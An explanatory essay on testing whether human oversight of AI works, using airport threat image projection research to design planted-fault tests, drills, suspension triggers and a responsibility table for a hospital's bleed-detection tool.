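*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check oversight. An auditor can use a checklist to check, for instance, whether there is a stop button and whether staff have had training. This is cheap, but oversight that doesn't work can still pass. The auditor can instead have overseers monitor the system for a set time and count the faulty outputs they catch. This test takes expertise and money, its results may not apply elsewhere, and it is unclear how often to repeat it after software updates or staff changes.

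They suggest using a checklist and adding an experiment where the checklist leaves doubt. A checklist can't show whether radiologists notice a bleed that the tool has marked "clear", so the hospital needs an experiment for that. It should also set the pass mark before testing, since Langer and colleagues warn that people can defend almost any arrangement in hindsight.

Airports have long tested their staff in this way. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to between 1% and 4% of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether it was fictional. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without it. Many countries require the method, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

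Planting threats can also counter the tendency to miss rare targets. Experiments in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* suggest that planted targets help mainly by making targets seem more common. The paper also cites research in which airports with threat image projection detected more threats than airports without it, though the airports may have differed in other ways.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes experiments with seven remedies for missing rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, but they also raised false alarms. In medicine, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not make screening more sensitive than using two readers, so a hospital shouldn't treat test cases as a better substitute for a second reader.

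The best evidence that the scores reflect how well screeners find real prohibited items comes from Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They analysed 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, and compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners found the item in 79% of these tests. A screener whose score on planted threats was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the item.

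Screeners found a larger share of the planted threats than of the real items, so the scores still overstate their performance. One reason may be that some planted images look fake, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to the laptop beside it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found such flaws in about one image in six. They estimated that removing the badly aligned images would raise the miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%, so fake-looking images probably don't explain the whole gap.

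Judging individual screeners takes a lot of data. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. About 100 planted threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for comparing groups. Experts recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for someone, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took an average of 214 planted threats per screener. As scores approached 90%, it became harder to tell good screeners from very good ones.

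The airport's system also lacked usable data on false alarms, so a screener who suspected every bag would have got a perfect score. It tested only how screeners read images, whereas covert tests also cover hand searches.

Planted threats can also help an organisation plan shifts. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre, describes a study in which screeners' detection fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. But GAO, the US government's audit office, found that airports had not sent complete planted-threat results to the national database, which limited their use in training.

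### Planting faults in the hospital

The invented hospital can use old scans with known diagnoses and choose the mark the tool shows on each. It should mark some scans that show bleeds "clear" and some healthy scans "suspected bleed". It should mark others correctly, so that it also learns how often radiologists overturn a correct mark.

AESIA keeps its forced-error mode out of live use, where it could cause a real mistake. The risk is greater in a hospital than at an airport, where software can remove a fictional bomb from the screen immediately. A fictional bleed on a scan could send a surgeon looking for a patient who doesn't exist while real patients wait. The hospital should therefore test on a copy of the system first, at normal working speed and with the usual interruptions. It could move to live testing if the software flags each planted scan as fictional before the report leaves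 the department.

Planting one scan per hundred would add about 440 scans a year, or about 37 for each of the 12 radiologists. If the airport figures apply here, that is enough to assess the team but too few to rank its members.

Even the team's result may be imprecise. Suppose the radiologists catch 51 (85%) of 60 planted bleeds marked "clear". The 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 92%, so the hospital would need more cases to know whether its staff meet a 90% target.

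### Drills, refusals and practice

Planted scans test one decision at a time. They don't show what would happen if a supplier's faulty update disabled the tool in every hospital in the region one evening, when neighbouring hospitals would be too busy to help. The hospital can rehearse this by switching off the ranking at a busy hour, with an extra radiologist on hand. It should measure how long staff take to notice, how long they take to change to the backup list and the longest time any patient waits.

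Organisations can neglect even compulsory drills. GAO found that between March 2011 and February 2013, security staff at about half of US airports with body scanners reported no results from required bomb drills on those machines.

The hospital also has to check that radiologists can refuse the tool without penalty. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI output quickly. A written right to overrule the tool gives radiologists little protection if a manager ranks them by reports per hour. The hospital can compare the ratings and shifts of staff who have switched the tool off with those of their colleagues, and ask staff anonymously whether they would switch it off. If nobody has refused the tool in a year, the tool may be excellent or staff may be afraid to refuse it, and planted faults can help show which.

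To preserve their skill, radiologists could work one session a week with the tool's marks hidden. The tool could still order the list of scans, so patients would keep most of the benefit, although a scan's position would give the radiologist a hint. Comparing radiologists' results on planted scans in these sessions from year to year would show whether their unaided skill is declining.

### When to suspend the tool

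The hospital should write down what triggers suspension of the tool before an incident occurs. Some triggers can be automatic, such as a failed check with the known bleed. A software update should also suspend the tool until it passes the tests again. Gaube and colleagues report that in air traffic control, a changed system often has to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before anyone uses it.

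An organisation that uses an error count as a trigger needs to calculate the threshold. If the tool normally misses 5% of the 84 bleeds that arrive in a week, it misses about four. A trigger of five would therefore go off often, even when the tool was performing normally. A trigger of ten would go off by chance about once in two years, and if the miss rate doubled, it would go off in about one week in three. This count excludes bleeds that both the tool and the radiologist missed, which may be discovered only when the patient returns.

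### If nobody can do the job

Tests may show that no realistic amount of training or staffing makes the oversight work. AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch their errors by reviewing only the outputs. It calls for supervising agents as they work. Gaube and colleagues think even this may be infeasible where many agents interact, and suggest building in limits before deployment.

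Suppose the hospital's radiologists catch only half of the bleeds that the tool marks "clear". It has five main options.

| Option | In the hospital | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Slower operation | Radiologists record a finding before they see the mark, which takes 8 minutes per scan instead of 6 | Four more hours of radiologists' time a day |
| Narrower setting | The tool ranks scans but never displays "clear" | Radiologists lose a second opinion on faint bleeds |
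| Independent automatic safeguard | A second maker's tool checks every scan | Another licence and up to twice as many false alarms, and both tools may miss the same bleeds |
| Later audit | A second radiologist rereads the "clear" scans next morning | About ten hours of reading a day, and some patients will already have suffered harm |
| Not deploying | Radiologists read scans in order of arrival, apart from those doctors mark as urgent | Patients whose bleeds the tool would have moved up wait longer |

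Slowing decisions down works only if people use the extra time to check them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls approval of every decision the strongest and slowest form of control, but warns that it turns into rubber-stamping when there are many decisions to approve.

The hospital's best choice is probably to remove the misleading "clear" mark but keep the ranking, which has its own safeguard in the 45-minute limit. It should then repeat the test, because radiologists might start treating a low position on the list as a sign that the scan is clear.

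In some systems, neither a person nor an automatic safeguard can prevent an irreversible harm. An organisation should not deploy such a system unless it has good evidence that more people would be harmed without it.

### Who does what when something fails

The hospital can now name a person who answers for each failure. In this table, the person who "answers" has to explain the failure and put it right, which is separate from legal liability. Software can carry out a decision that somebody made in advance, but a person still has to answer for that decision.

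| Failure | Detects | Decides | Intervenes | Records | Reports | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool ranks a bleed too low | List software, after 45 minutes | Clinical lead, by setting the limit in advance | Radiologist reads the scan next | List software | Safety officer, to the maker | Clinical lead |
| Tool marks a bleed "clear" | Radiologist | Radiologist | Radiologist corrects the report and phones the emergency doctor | Radiologist | Radiologist, to the safety officer | Radiologist for the reading, maker for the mark |
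| False alarms crowd the list | Safety officer | Clinical lead | Maker adjusts the tool | Safety officer | Safety officer, to the maker | Maker |
| Tool stops working | Automatic check with a known bleed | Clinical lead, by setting the rule in advance | List software returns to order of arrival | Server log | IT manager, to the clinical lead and maker | IT manager |
| Tool gets worse for one group of patients | Safety officer | Clinical lead | Clinical lead suspends it for that group | Safety officer | Clinical lead, to the maker and compliance officer | Clinical lead for its use, maker for its accuracy |
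| Scans arrive faster than staff can read them | List software, when four are waiting | Duty manager | Backup radiologist starts work | Duty manager | Duty manager, to the medical director | Medical director |
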